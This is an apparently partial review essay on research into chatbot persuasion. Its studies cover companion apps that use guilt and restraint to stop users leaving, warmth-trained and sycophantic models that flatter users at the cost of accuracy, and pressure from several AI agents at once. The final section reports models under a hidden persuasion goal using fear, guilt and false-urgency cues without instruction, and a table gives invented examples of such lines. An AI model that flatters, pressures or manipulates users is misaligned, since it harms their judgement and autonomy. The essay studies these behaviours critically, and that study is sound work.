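*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot that was raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each version combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. The 360 participants talked to the chatbot for three minutes, then each received a virtual €10 and decided how much to donate.

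Donations did not differ reliably between the eight versions of the chatbot, or between emotional and rational appeals. People gave more with the pessimistic chatbots, which were instructed to dwell on loss and never mention hope. This difference was very small and of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers had predicted the opposite.

The pessimistic chatbots had a much clearer effect on how people felt than on how much they gave. Participants were unhappier after talking to them, trusted them less and thought them less competent. The extra giving could equally have been chance. If it was real, it came from people who liked the experience less, similar to the companion app users who stayed because of curiosity and anger.

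The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from emotional appeals. With about 180 people on each side of that comparison, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 SD or more, and 0.3 SD is as large as the average effect of frightening messages in older research. The contrast between emotional and rational appeals was also blurred. When Genç and colleagues asked a separate group to identify the chatbots' styles, fewer than half of those who met a pessimistic, rational version recognised it as rational. Every participant in the main study talked to some version of the fundraiser, so without a control group the study could not establish whether any version increased giving.

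Genç and colleagues found that people who felt more empathy for the cause gave more, by €1.89 for each extra point of empathy. But none of the eight versions of the chatbot aroused noticeably more empathy than the others, so the study doesn't show that a chatbot can raise more money by arousing empathy. The researchers also measured empathy after the donation, and someone who has just given away €8 has a reason to report caring about displaced animals.

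## Influence through warmth, flattery and attachment

A chatbot that someone talks to every evening could influence that person gradually, over many conversations, rather than through a single appeal. Suppose the resident in the school-road example has spent three months telling a companion chatbot about her divorce before it mentions the road. Because she likes it, she may not examine its claims very closely. She is used to taking its advice, so she may accept its figures about the trial. She may also not want to disappoint it, and it can raise the subject again when she returns the next day.

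Some studies of this slower form of influence measure whether people stay longer, some measure whether they become surer of what they already think, and a few measure whether they adopt a new view. Evidence for one outcome is often taken as evidence for another, although someone could talk to a chatbot every night without changing any opinions.

Many young people already have conversations of this kind, although the figures vary widely with the question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of American teenagers say they talk to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations", and nearly half of American adults under 30 have asked one for relationship advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026)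 reports that 12 per cent of American teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support, citing earlier work. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure as high as 70 per cent for American teenagers' use of AI companions. In its own survey of 2,028 British adults, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 per cent did so daily. Most had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, so the issue isn't limited to companion apps.

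### Keeping people from leaving

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, exchange four messages and then announce that it was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, used none. The tactics appeared after only four messages, so they were evidently not limited to users who had grown attached.

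The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from the apps. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how inclined they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Time stayed (seconds) | Further messages | Inclination to quit (0–100) |
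|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

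The most effective reply relied on curiosity and could have come from a stranger. The needy reply kept people chatting less than half as long and made them much more inclined to quit, so an app that used it might lose customers in exchange for an extra half minute of conversation. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement. De Freitas and colleagues had thought this likely, because guilt usually needs an established relationship and these participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes.

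Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so staying was easier for them than for someone who actually needed to leave. Even so, when the researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, they found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared conversations that lasted 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. The promise of "one more thing" worked equally well after both. This shows that the tactic doesn't need a relationship, but it can't show whether a relationship would strengthen other tactics, because 15 minutes is too short to form one.

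### Four weeks of company

Kirk and colleagues gave people much longer to grow attached. Their 2,028 participants talked to the model Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used steering, a technique that directly adjusts a model's internal activity, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", and randomly assigned one to each participant. The relationship-seeking versions used humour, simulated emotion, claimed to have had their own experiences and took a personal interest in the user.

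At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Attachment to the relationship-seeking versions grew, however. Averaged over the month, people who had one were 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold version, and this gap widened from week to week. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. About 23 per cent of all participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that this happens to one additional person for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one.

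Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version of the model, and the strongest version put people off. Participants didn't find the relationship-seeking versions any more helpful. Their reliance on the model, a measure that included acting on its advice, rose by only 2.7 points. If attachment makes people easier to influence, the effect should begin to show in that measure.

A sceptic could argue that attachment follows from loneliness, because lonely people seek out companions and would grow attached to almost anything that answered them. Surveys can't rule this out. Ibrahim and colleagues mention recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but it is unclear which leads to which.

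Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to warm or cold versions of the model. Lonely people were equally likely to get either, so the extra attachment to the warm version must have come from how the model behaved. But the increase was a modest 6 points, and the participants were ordinary adults who had not gone looking for a companion. Loneliness could still explain most of the difference in attachment between them and someone who talks to Replika for three hours a night. The month of conversations had no detectable effect on participants' loneliness or social connection, whichever version they had.

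### What a warm chatbot says

Making a chatbot warmer can also change the information it gives. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

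The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user included a false belief with the question, such as that London is the capital of France. When the user expressed sadness, the gap was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without personal context. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't damaged their abilities in general. Two models that the researchers trained to be cold were about as accurate as before, or more accurate. *Nature* published the study in April 2026 under a slightly more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

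In the school-road example, suppose the resident writes that she is worn out and that the closure will add half an hour to her drive. A warm model is more likely to sympathise without correcting her estimate, even though the trial found a delay of two minutes. The experiments involved no users, so they show how a model is likely to respond to a sad person, but not what she will believe afterwards.

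These extra errors tend to favour what the user already thinks, so warmth by itself should be better at entrenching opinions than at changing them. A company that wanted to use a warm chatbot to change minds would have to train or instruct it to disagree with users, which warmth training makes it less likely to do.

### Flattery and certainty

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. Cheng and colleagues studied how this affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, those with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those with a non-sycophantic one. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They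 trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

It is hard to tell how much of that difference came from flattery. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering chatbot may have made people surer of themselves, the critical one may have made them less sure, or both may have happened. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

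Another experiment tested agreement and warmth separately. In it, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that either took their side or didn't, in either a warm or a machine-like style. Replies that took their side made people feel more in the right, but the warm style made no detectable difference to their judgement. In a third experiment, some participants were told that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but its agreement affected their judgement just as much.

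Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on political opinions about gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic AI chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some participants talked to a chatbot that affirmed their view, some to one that questioned it, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. The affirming chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less extreme and less certain.

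The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the parts of flattery separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated it or disagreed with it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, and validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This supports the view that chatbots sway people mainly through facts, even when they flatter. If a chatbot praises the resident for opposing the closure, she will enjoy the conversation, but she will become surer mainly if it also tells her about the traffic jam on the detour.

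Enjoyment may still matter indirectly, by affecting which chatbot people go back to. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the questioning ones highly biased.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral chatbot for comparison and followed people for longer. In their main trial, 1,364 Americans either talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks or talked to no chatbot. Participants chose from topics in which the user was considering or had already done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

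The people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt surer of their perspective than those who used the challenging one, but no surer than those who used the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who talked once to a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict were no more likely to blame the other person than those who talked to a neutral one. These results suggest that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found arose because the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves.

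These findings are harder to reconcile with the political experiments, where flattery did increase certainty. One possible reason is that a chatbot can cite many one-sided facts about gun control but has only the user's account of a quarrel. No experiment has yet tested this by using the same flattering chatbot on both kinds of topic.

Where people wanted to go for advice did change over the three weeks. People usually prefer to ask friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations, and intended more strongly to act on its advice. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people as before.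 The effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties, which is further evidence that loneliness isn't the whole explanation.

These differences are small, but they could matter for persuasion later. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that friends and relatives can correct a distorted judgement by pushing back. If the resident asks the chatbot, rather than the neighbour who drives the detour every day, about the road, she won't hear from the person best placed to tell her the chatbot is wrong.

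### Adopting a new view

Warmth did not help a chatbot change people's minds in the most direct test of that effect. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, told 407 people about an imaginary city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments with everyone. The assistant was neutral with some participants and warm with others, greeting them, praising their questions and adding emojis. The researchers also varied whether it explained its points with analogies from the participant's own job or hobbies.

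The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal analogies made it less persuasive. Adding both worked better than adding only one, but no better than the plain version. In every group, including the one with the plain assistant, most people who had approved the budget changed their decision after the conversation.

People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but warmth didn't persuade people by raising their trust. People may instead come to trust a source because it persuaded them. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, so the study comes close to testing whether emotional appeal adds anything to content. But an emoji from an unfamiliar chatbot conveys little warmth. The result suggests that designers shouldn't expect much from a friendly tone, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot that has been someone's companion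 for several months.

People don't seem to need to like a chatbot for it to change their views. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot shifted people's moral judgements even though they found it no more likeable or convincing than the control chatbot. Only 53 people gave those ratings, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference in liking.

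In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious and has feelings than those who used a cold version. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Attachment may not have caused the change, because the relationship-seeking versions also simulated emotions and claimed to have lived through things, which gave participants a month of misleading evidence about whether AI is conscious and has feelings. Half the participants discussed British policy during the month, but the trial's results cover their relationship with the model, their wellbeing and their beliefs about AI, not their opinions on those policies.

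No study described here shows that attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive when it argues for a new view. Velez and colleagues tracked trust during their eight-week field experiment and found little effect on political opinions, but they didn't experimentally vary how much people trusted the assistant.

A chatbot that wins a user over by agreeing with her may still have little power to change her mind, because it has to stop agreeing to do so, and people tend to see a chatbot that disagrees with them as biased. But its earlier agreement could also make it more persuasive, since an objection from a friend who nearly always takes your side can be hard to dismiss. Which of these happens may depend on whether the user has come to respect the chatbot's judgement or only to enjoy its approval.

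An experiment could settle much of this by randomly giving people a warm or a cold chatbot for a month, then having a chatbot argue against something they believe. Half of each group would hear the argument from the chatbot they knew, and half would hear the same claims from an unfamiliar one with the same manner. If attachment makes a chatbot more persuasive, the familiar chatbot's advantage over the unfamiliar one should be larger among people who had the warm version. Researchers can already use *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations with 770 Italian adults in four waves, to check whether trust and persuasion rise together over time, but showing that attachment came first would require the random assignment.

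## Whether a chatbot can exert social pressure

When several AI agents agree with each other, people often change their answers to match. If the question has a right answer, they seem to do this mainly because they treat the agreement as evidence. There is much less evidence that people give way to win an AI's approval. A single chatbot may have an advantage over a human persuader because people don't bother to argue with it.

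### Asch's lines

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on group pressure. A participant sat with six to eight other people and had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. But the others in the room were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time on those trials. The average across 44 close replications was 25 per cent.

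Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33 per cent, which fell to 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. They also asked about politics, for example whether the Swiss government should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38 per cent.

Paying people for correct answers helps separate the two kinds of social influence. Normative influence should weaken, because someone who can see that the group is wrong loses money by going along with it. Informational influence should strengthen, because someone who is unsure has more reason to rely on other people. An earlier study of 90 people by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, found both patterns in eyewitness identification. Money roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. People mostly ask chatbots about things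 they can't check at a glance, so informational influence is likely to matter more with chatbots than it did in Asch's line-judging experiments.

### When the others are machines

Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford developed the "computers are social actors" theory in the 1990s. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings. In one of the group's experiments, people rated a computer more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than when they gave it on a different one. If the theory extends to group pressure, a row of machines should affect people much as Asch's helpers did.

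Researchers have tested this with robots and got conflicting results. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, summarise three of the studies:

- Brandstetter and colleagues recreated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity.
- Salomons and colleagues did find conformity. Their participants played a game that had no objectively correct answers, and changed their choice to match the robots' 29 per cent of the time. People who hadn't seen the robots' choices ended up matching them 6 per cent of the time.
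- Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots, while adults tended to resist.

Task difficulty may explain some of the conflict. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, note that people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but rely on robots more when they are unsure, such as when judging someone's emotions. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026), in *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, describe research in which normative influence was stronger from humans, while informational influence was about equally strong from computers, robots and humans.

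That would explain why adults disagreed with robots that were plainly wrong about a line. They didn't need the robots' evidence and had little reason to fear embarrassment in front of them. On this account, people treat machines as social actors more readily when they want advice than when they want approval.

### Three kinds of pressure

A chatbot could put social pressure on the resident in the school-road example in at least three ways.

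| What happens | Example | Likely influence |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot reports what most people think | "Most people on your street already back the closure." | Mainly informational; also normative if she cares what the neighbours think of her |
| One chatbot disapproves or keeps pressing | "I'm surprised that two minutes matter so much to you." | Normative if she cares what the chatbot thinks of her; informational if it adds new arguments |
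| Several AI agents agree with each other | Three assistants with different names each support the closure | Informational if she thinks they reached their views separately; normative if she feels left out |

When a chatbot tells a user in a private conversation what most people think, the user's main reason to go along is that the majority may be right. Franzen and Mader describe an online experiment in which 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer. They chose that answer more often when they were paid for correct answers, as would be expected if they followed the majority because it might be right (informational influence).

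A majority can also sway political opinions that people give in private. In a 1950s study by Richard Crutchfield, people answered anonymously after seeing what the rest of their group had apparently said. Of the 50 who saw the others agree that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, 58 per cent agreed too, compared with 19 per cent of 40 people who answered alone. Crutchfield's participants saw what looked like other people's actual answers, whereas a chatbot's user sees only the chatbot's claim about what the majority thinks. That may be one reason why, in the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a chatbot to cite other people's agreement worked no better than just telling it to persuade.

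### Disapproval and persistence

The evidence on disapproval from a single chatbot is limited. When the companion apps complained about users saying goodbye, users stayed less than a minute longer, and many of them were just being polite. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, people who took advice from a single AI rated the pressure they felt between 1.2 and 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Persistence can sway people, but it usually comes with arguments. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 22 secondary school students work through a geometry problem with a robot that had a human-like face. Every student produced evidence pointing to the correct solution. The robot then proposed and defended a wrong one. Three students accepted it immediately, another 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out.

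The researchers had the robot argue in a neutral tone, without appealing to authority or liking, so they regard its influence as informational. Students may still have given in because they were tired of arguing or didn't want to seem rude. The study had no comparison group in which the robot only repeated its answer, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from persistence.

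To isolate the effect of a chatbot's disapproval, researchers would have to give two groups the same arguments and have the chatbot express disappointment to only one. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Several agents with one opinion

The most direct test of an AI majority on social issues comes from *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents had names and cartoon faces, but participants knew they were AIs. The agents opposed the participant's view on one topic and supported it on the other. Every group heard the same prepared arguments, so five agents offered no more arguments than one did.

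People who met three agents that disagreed with them moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who met one such agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents were not clearly more persuasive than one, although people felt more obliged to agree with them. On average, people rated this feeling about 3.8 out of 7 with either three or five agents, and 2.9 with one.

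Some participants described something like the discomfort of Asch's experiment. One said the agents resembled a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But when asked directly, only a minority reported feeling pressure: one of the 31 people who met a single agent, four of the 32 who met three, and six of the 30 who met five. An AI host also drew attention to the majority by pointing out that the other agents all agreed.

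Song and colleagues suggest that five agents may have pushed too hard and provoked reactance, the urge to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. This is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the gap between three agents and five could easily be due to chance. The advantage of three agents over one appeared for video games but not for self-driving cars.

They conclude that the agents exerted normative but not informational influence, because ratings of informational influence did not rise with the number of agents. But one question behind those ratings asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, and someone who gave in to pressure could answer yes as readily as someone who found the agents credible. The study is therefore better evidence that a group of agents can make some people feel pressure than that people ignore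 the agents' agreement as evidence.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement among AIs is stronger evidence when they are more independent of one another. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and make their mistakes independently. All three will be right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and all three wrong 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so when they agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time (34.3 ÷ 37.0). But if the three are copies of one system and always give the same answer, their shared answer is still right only 70 per cent of the time. A resident who asks three chatbots built on the same model about the school road may therefore learn no more than by asking one.

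Tsuchiya and Baba studied questions that had right answers. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind from short profiles: whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, then answered again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time, but the AIs often disagreed. Participants were right about 64 per cent of the time before seeing advice.

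The table shows the results with three advisers. The last two columns cover cases in which the participant was right at first and most of the AIs were wrong.

| Prediction | Switched to the majority's answer: AIs unanimous | Switched to the majority's answer: AIs split 2–1 | Kept a correct answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a correct answer: AIs split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
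| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

When all three AIs were wrong about somebody's income, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it about four times in five. Following the AIs was still sensible overall, because unanimous advice was usually right. People with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one when judging income (about 74 per cent against 71) and dating (68 against 64), with no clear difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any of the three topics.

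People switched to the majority's answer less often when one of the five AIs disagreed with the rest. The rate was 38 per cent on reoffending, down from 67 per cent when all five agreed, and on dating it fell from 65 to 42 per cent. Similarly, in Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut participants' errors to about a quarter. But Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomise whether the AIs agreed. Unanimous advice may have come more often on cases where the profile clearly favoured one answer, which would also affect how readily people switched.

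Most of this influence looks informational. Average ratings of pressure never rose above 1.6 on the scale from 0 to 6. In a second study, another 88 people got advice from three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational manner, and they relied on it no more than earlier participants had on advice from the plain versions. If participants had been trying to fit in with the group, the more human-like advisers should have had more influence. Some participants described pressure, including one who "had to go along" with a majority, so normative influence may have affected a few people without changing the average much.

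These results can be consistent with those of Song and colleagues. A person predicting an income wants to be right and can treat three matching answers as a clue. Someone discussing video games has less reason to think an opinion is truer because a third AI shares it, but can still feel outnumbered.

### An AI that changes its mind

An AI agent can also join the user as a fellow target of persuasion. In Sasaki and Inaba's experiment, 480 people in Japan had a text conversation with a chatbot that encouraged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three-quarters of them, a second AI agent called Yuu took part in this role. Yuu began by raising doubts. In two of the three versions it was persuaded halfway through, and in the third it never was. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu about their own habits before the persuasion began.

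Sasaki and Inaba conclude that people follow an AI that gives in to persuasion. After a friendly chat with the AI, Yuu, participants' attitudes improved by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale when it came round than when it held out. But the comparison with people who never met Yuu supports this conclusion less strongly. These people, who had an ordinary one-to-one conversation, improved by 0.36 points more than those who saw Yuu hold out, so seeing a friendly Yuu come round added only about 0.27 points, which could be due to chance. Without the friendly chat, people who saw Yuu come round improved slightly less than people who never met it.

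The clearer finding is therefore that an unconvinced companion makes persuasion less effective. This could be social influence, because Yuu's doubts may have made it easier for participants to keep their own. It could also be due to what the agent said, since an agent that stays unconvinced keeps raising doubts that the participant might not have thought of.

Participants reported that their acceptance of the advice rose sharply in the same turn that Yuu came to accept it. This suggests that Yuu influenced them at that moment, but they gave these ratings after the conversation, while rereading it and also rating how far Yuu had accepted the advice at each point. They may have remembered their own change of mind as matching Yuu's more closely than it did.

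### Agents in human groups

AI agents can influence a group without arguing for anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, ran a game with groups of 24 players, with different proportions of humans and AI agents. The game had 40 rounds, with new random pairs in each. Both partners described the same abstract shape in one sentence and earned more if their descriptions were similar. Players knew that some players might be AIs, but not how many or which.

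| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher than with no agents |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 15% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 (about 4% higher) |

In groups with a few agents, the agents adapted to the humans, and the final descriptions were based on words like "rabbit" and "sit". The humans moved towards the agents' wording when agents were the majority, and those groups ended up listing triangles and squares. Humans in the majority-agent groups were less satisfied with the final description, even though they had helped to produce it.

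Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity pressure. But the game paid people to match their partners, so a player surrounded by agents had a financial reason to describe triangles, even without believing that this description was better or fearing anyone's disapproval. The experiment also tested each proportion of agents in only one group of 24, and the group with 75 per cent agents contained six humans, so differences between the groups could partly reflect who was in them. The experiment shows how agents might change a group's shared language, but it doesn't show that they can change its opinions.

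### Arguing less with a machine

People may also be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person. In both groups, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view.

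People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, writing fewer phrases beginning with "but" or "however" and giving fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said this was because it couldn't really hold an opinion or because its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine.

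This matters because arguing back reminds people of the reasons for their own view. The resident might tell a neighbour about the delay at the level crossing but not bother typing it to a chatbot.

Three further results support this explanation:

- When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, they argued with it more, and its advantage over a supposed human shrank.
- The same happened when the researchers gave participants the goal of persuading their partner.
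- When participants got a one-way message that they couldn't answer, the AI had no advantage.

In Tomaino's experiments, the supposed AI persuaded people by lowering their resistance rather than by social pressure. Social pressure gives a person an extra reason to agree, such as wanting other people's approval or taking their judgement as evidence. The supposed AI offered no such reason, and people did less to defend their own view. Social pressure should also have been stronger from a supposed human, whose approval people are more likely to want, yet the supposed human was less persuasive. Telling people that the AI could change its mind made it seem more like a person, which should have increased any social pressure it exerted, but its advantage got smaller.

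Other studies suggest that people lower their guard with an AI. According to Stanford University (2025), Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them, partly because they thought an AI was less biased and less intent on persuading them. The magazine Reason describes debates in which people moved further towards their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI. The researchers speculate that losing an argument to a machine hurts people's pride less. If so, not being a full social actor makes a chatbot more persuasive. The debate evidence is weaker than Tomaino's because participants judged for themselves whether their opponent was an AI, and the quality of its arguments may have influenced their judgement.

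A chatbot can persuade people without being labelled as AI, and the label may not always help. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised them as AI. Also, few people have much at stake in Tomaino's example of when to exercise. People may well argue with a chatbot about abortion even if they think they can't change its mind.

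Chen and colleagues' result appears to be the opposite of Tomaino's. After the description game, they showed players nine of their past exchanges and asked whether each partner had been a human or an AI, and how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. Players were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI. This held after the researchers accounted for the description's length and its similarity to the player's own description and the group's. The pattern reversed in the group with 75 per cent agents. The reversal was statistically significant, but only six people provided the answers.

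The two studies differ in what could have caused their results. Tomaino's team decided what participants believed about their partner, so that belief can explain the difference in persuasion. Chen and colleagues asked players to guess, and a player who disliked a stiff, geometrical description may have guessed for the same reason that it came from an AI. The style would then have caused both the guess and the reluctance.

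Both findings could also be right, since using someone's wording is different from accepting their arguments. The resident might refuse to let a chatbot write her letter to the council because she wants it to sound like her, but still believe what the chatbot told her about the traffic.

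## How often chatbots use these tactics without being told to

A chatbot with a hidden goal may manipulate people even if nobody has told it to. In Google DeepMind's experiments, about one reply in 11 contained a manipulative cue when the model had a side to argue for but no instruction to use such cues. The rate was about one in 50 when the same model only had to help simulated users make up their minds.

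In these experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, separately from efficacy, which is how much people change after talking to it. A model that often uses such cues may change people less than one that never does.

### A hidden goal, with and without instructions to manipulate

The experiments tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some discussed a public policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a steady investment fund and a risky one. A third group chose between two invented health supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves some people groggy, and a slower one with few side effects.

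In each domain, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

- **Goal plus cues.** The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Goal only.** The chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
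- **Cards.** There was no chatbot. People turned over static cards that favoured one side.

The researchers looked for eight cues, which they chose after consulting outside experts. The examples here are invented.

| Cue | School-road example |
|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | "If the road stays open, a child will die there this term." |
| Appeal to guilt | "You'd be putting your commute ahead of their lives." |
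| Othering and maligning | "The people against this are selfish drivers who've never cared about the town." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Every decent family on your street has signed. Don't be the odd one out." |
| Doubt in one's environment | "The local paper won't tell you the truth about that road." |
| Doubt in one's perception | "Ten minutes at the crossing? You're probably misremembering." |
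| False promise | "Back the closure and your house will gain a fifth in value." |
| False urgency | "You have to decide tonight." (The consultation lasts another month.) |

The definition of an appeal to fear covers only dangers that the chatbot exaggerates or makes up, so frightening the resident with an accurate account of a real collision would not count.

### How reliable the counts are

A second language model judged whether each reply contained a cue. In tests on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, it was right 94.8 per cent of the time. On a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3 per cent of the time, and the raters disagreed with about 30 per cent of the cues it found.

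The human raters may have been part of the problem. On a small sample of the hard cases, experts agreed slightly more with the AI judge than with the lay raters, but they agreed little with either. Their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and just below zero with the lay raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The counts are therefore fairly trustworthy for blatant manipulation but rough for anything subtler.

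The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judge there. Cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common. Pressure to conform was less common, and the paper doesn't mention it when discussing which cues went with belief change.

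The rate per reply understates how many people see a cue, because each conversation had at least five replies. If the 8.8 per cent of replies with a cue were spread at random, about 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because cues are likely to cluster in particular conversations.

### More manipulation, but not much more persuasion

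The table, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of people in each condition who changed in the direction the chatbot or cards favoured. People "strengthened" a view if they started out neutral or already leaning that way and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

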